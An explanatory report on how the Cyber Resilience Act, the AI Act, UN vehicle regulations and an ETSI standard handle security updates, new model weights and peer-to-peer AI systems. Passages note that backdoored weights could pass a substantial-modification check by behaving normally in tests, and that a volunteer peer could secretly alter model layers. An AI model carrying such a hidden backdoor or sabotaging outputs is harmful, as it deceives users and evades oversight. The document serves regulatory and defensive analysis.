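Where technically feasible, makers must deliver security updates separately from new functions, so that users can fix a flaw without accepting other changes. This is difficult when the fix changes a model's weights. If a camera maker retrains a model so that a pattern on a shirt no longer fools it, the new weights may also change the model's output for unrelated images. A filter that detects the pattern would be easier to deliver separately.

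Makers must also report severe security incidents, and any vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to TechInformed, a final report adds details of the severity, impact and corrective action. This duty began on 11 September 2026 and, according to Jones Day (2026), covers products that were already on the market. Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

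The servers that distribute security updates do not count as part of the product, according to Orrick's summary of the official guidance. The maker is still responsible for the updates themselves. The draft of that guidance, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), states that makers must keep updates secure throughout the support period.

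### When an update creates a new product

Some updates change a product so much that the CRA treats the result as a new one. The act calls this a substantial modification, meaning a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The size of the update does not matter. The draft guidance, from March 2026, gives these examples:

| Update | Substantial modification? | Reason |
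|---|---|---|
| A program that displays data from machines can now control them | Yes | It has a new purpose |
| A messaging app gains group chats | No | The maker had already assessed the risks of adding them |
| An app adds a "remember me" option | Yes | Attackers could steal the stored login details, a risk the maker had not assessed |
| A maker fixes a bug that let attackers bypass the login | No | The fix only reduces risk |
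| To fix a flaw, a maker moves file encryption from the user's device to its own server | Yes | Files now leave the device |

A maker can avoid some later assessments by planning ahead, as the group chat example shows. If the maker describes a future function and addresses its risks in the first assessment, adding that function later does not create a new product.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product, or has someone else do it, legally becomes its manufacturer, even if another company designed the original. The new manufacturer has to show that the modified product complies, but does not have to repeat tests on unaffected parts.

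The Commission adopted the final guidance in July 2026. Orrick describes much the same test in the final version, which is not legally binding.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 15 of the AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which include some biometric systems and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to fool the system, which are attacks that a valid signature cannot reveal.

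A high-risk AI system that meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also counts as meeting those of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its CRA declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. Makers therefore don't have to prove the same things twice.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply. The table lists the new dates with those of the CRA.

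| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses on the act's own list, including some biometrics (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA: most other duties, including security updates |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

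High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a maker has sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same type and model. This gives makers a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even when a new one would be safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

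Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. The EU plans to add similar requirements to its vehicle legislation instead.

### A voluntary standard for AI

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) deals with models more directly than the laws do. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted this version in December 2025. The standard assigns most of the work to developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who put it into use, though one company can be both.

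Developers and operators need "processes and tools to track, authenticate, manage version control and secure their assets". Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" they supply to others, so that recipients can check the files. They must also provide security updates "where possible", and operators must pass these on to users. Operators must tell users before updating a model. Google does not do this when it updates the model in Chrome.

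The standard marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". It recommends, but does not require, that after a major update developers act "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and evaluate the model's security again. The standard does not define "major", so a developer could decide that an update to a small data file, like the one in CrowdStrike's faulty update, is not major.

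The standard requires hashes but does not specifically require digital signatures or protection against rollback and freeze attacks. A developer who wants those protections needs a more detailed design, such as TUF or the IETF's manifest.

The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation as the basis for the standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard was developed from British and American guidelines and a British code of practice. No law requires makers to follow it, but a customer can require it by contract.

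### New weights without new code

Suppose a carmaker sends out new weights for a lane-keeping model, and a camera maker sends out new weights for a person-detection model. Neither company changes any program code.

Regulation 156 defines software to include data as well as instructions, so the car's new weights are a software update. The carmaker has to record the new version and check whether the approval for the car's steering is still valid. Because the carmaker holds that approval, it is responsible for the update even if a supplier trained the model.

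The camera's update is less straightforward because it changes the model's weights. The CRA defines software as computer code, which the draft guidance describes as instructions that a processor can execute, directly or after translation. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so on a narrow reading they are not software. New weights can still be a substantial modification, because the product is the whole camera and any change to it can be one. Weights that only reduce false alarms probably don't qualify, but weights that allow the camera to recognise individual faces probably do, unless the maker had already planned for this and assessed the risks.

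The narrow definition could matter more when someone publishes weights alone, as many people do on model hubs, because a file that contains only numbers might not be a software product under the CRA. A company that builds those weights into a camera would still be responsible for the camera.

The AI Act's rules apply to the AI system as a whole, so the question of code does not arise. Under the Act's own definition, a substantial modification is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A camera that only detects people is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that identifies them by their faces could be.

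| Text | New weights for the car | New weights for the camera | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | A software update, which may require an extended approval | Not covered | The carmaker |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not covered | A change to the product, and a substantial one if it brings a new purpose or unassessed risks | The camera maker, or whoever makes a substantial modification |
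| AI Act | Covered mainly through future vehicle legislation | Covered only if the system is high-risk | The provider, or whoever makes a substantial modification |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A new version to track and, if major, to test again | The same | The developer and the system operator, if they follow the standard |

Deciding whether new weights add a risk may be harder than deciding whether they are software. The Commission's draft suggests checking whether an update adds interfaces, makes new attacks possible, or makes known attacks easier or more harmful. If it does none of these, it is probably not a substantial modification. New weights with a hidden backdoor could easily pass this check, because the model would use the same interfaces as before and behave normally in tests. An honest maker could then conclude that the camera needs no new assessment.

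### Systems without a single maker

None of these texts fits a peer-to-peer system well. Regulation 156 depends on a manufacturer that holds an approval, and the CRA depends on someone who puts a product on the market.

The CRA's rules on open-source software come closest to addressing who is responsible for a jointly trained model. Orrick explains that responsibility lies with whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases, not with contributors who supply code without controlling releases. By analogy, a volunteer who sends local updates to a shared model would not be responsible for the result, but a team that selects the updates and publishes the weights might be. Covenant-72B had a validator that chose which updates to accept, so it was not fully decentralised.

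Software offered free of charge is generally not considered to be on the market under the CRA, so its publisher may have few duties. The exception is when the publisher makes money from it in other ways, such as by requiring users' personal data for purposes beyond security or compatibility. A company that builds free software into a product it sells must check that software with due diligence, but does not become responsible for the free software's own compliance.

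The gap is probably widest when strangers run parts of a finished model for each other, as in Petals. A volunteer who secretly alters a few layers can change the model's answers without releasing any new software to the user, and the altered layers run on a machine that no manufacturer controls. ETSI's definition of a developer includes individuals who adapt a model, so the standard could apply to this volunteer, but a saboteur is unlikely to follow a voluntary standard.

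These laws can therefore apply to companies that sell products based on peer-to-peer models, and perhaps to the people who coordinate a network. They offer little protection against a dishonest peer, so the network has to detect or exclude such peers itself.

### Cost and delay

Makers object to having to check every update against legal definitions. In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE called for rules that do not require "extensive legal analysis for each update" and that exempt security updates by default.

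The Commission largely accepted the second point, and under its draft, security updates are generally not substantial modifications. But it kept exceptions, such as the fix that moved encryption to a server, so makers still have to judge each update. A company that releases new weights every week for five years would make 260 such judgements. Most should be quick if the original assessment was thorough, and the right to reuse old tests limits the work required for the rest.

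A newer version of UN Regulation 156 may require carmakers to change their update management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). The approval process could also delay a security fix that alters an approved function.

Regulators argue that the CRA was needed because digital products had inadequate security and their makers did not provide timely updates, according to the law firm Willkie's *European Commission issues guidance to help businesses comply with the CRA* (2026). The objection about delay is weaker for security fixes, because the act requires makers to provide them promptly.

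The European Union accepted that the burden of the AI Act had become "heavier than expected". The technical standards that makers needed were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise makers. Keeping the original dates would have forced makers to prepare for requirements without knowing how to meet them. The 12-to-16-month postponement makes compliance easier, but also lets makers sell more high-risk systems that qualify for the exemption.
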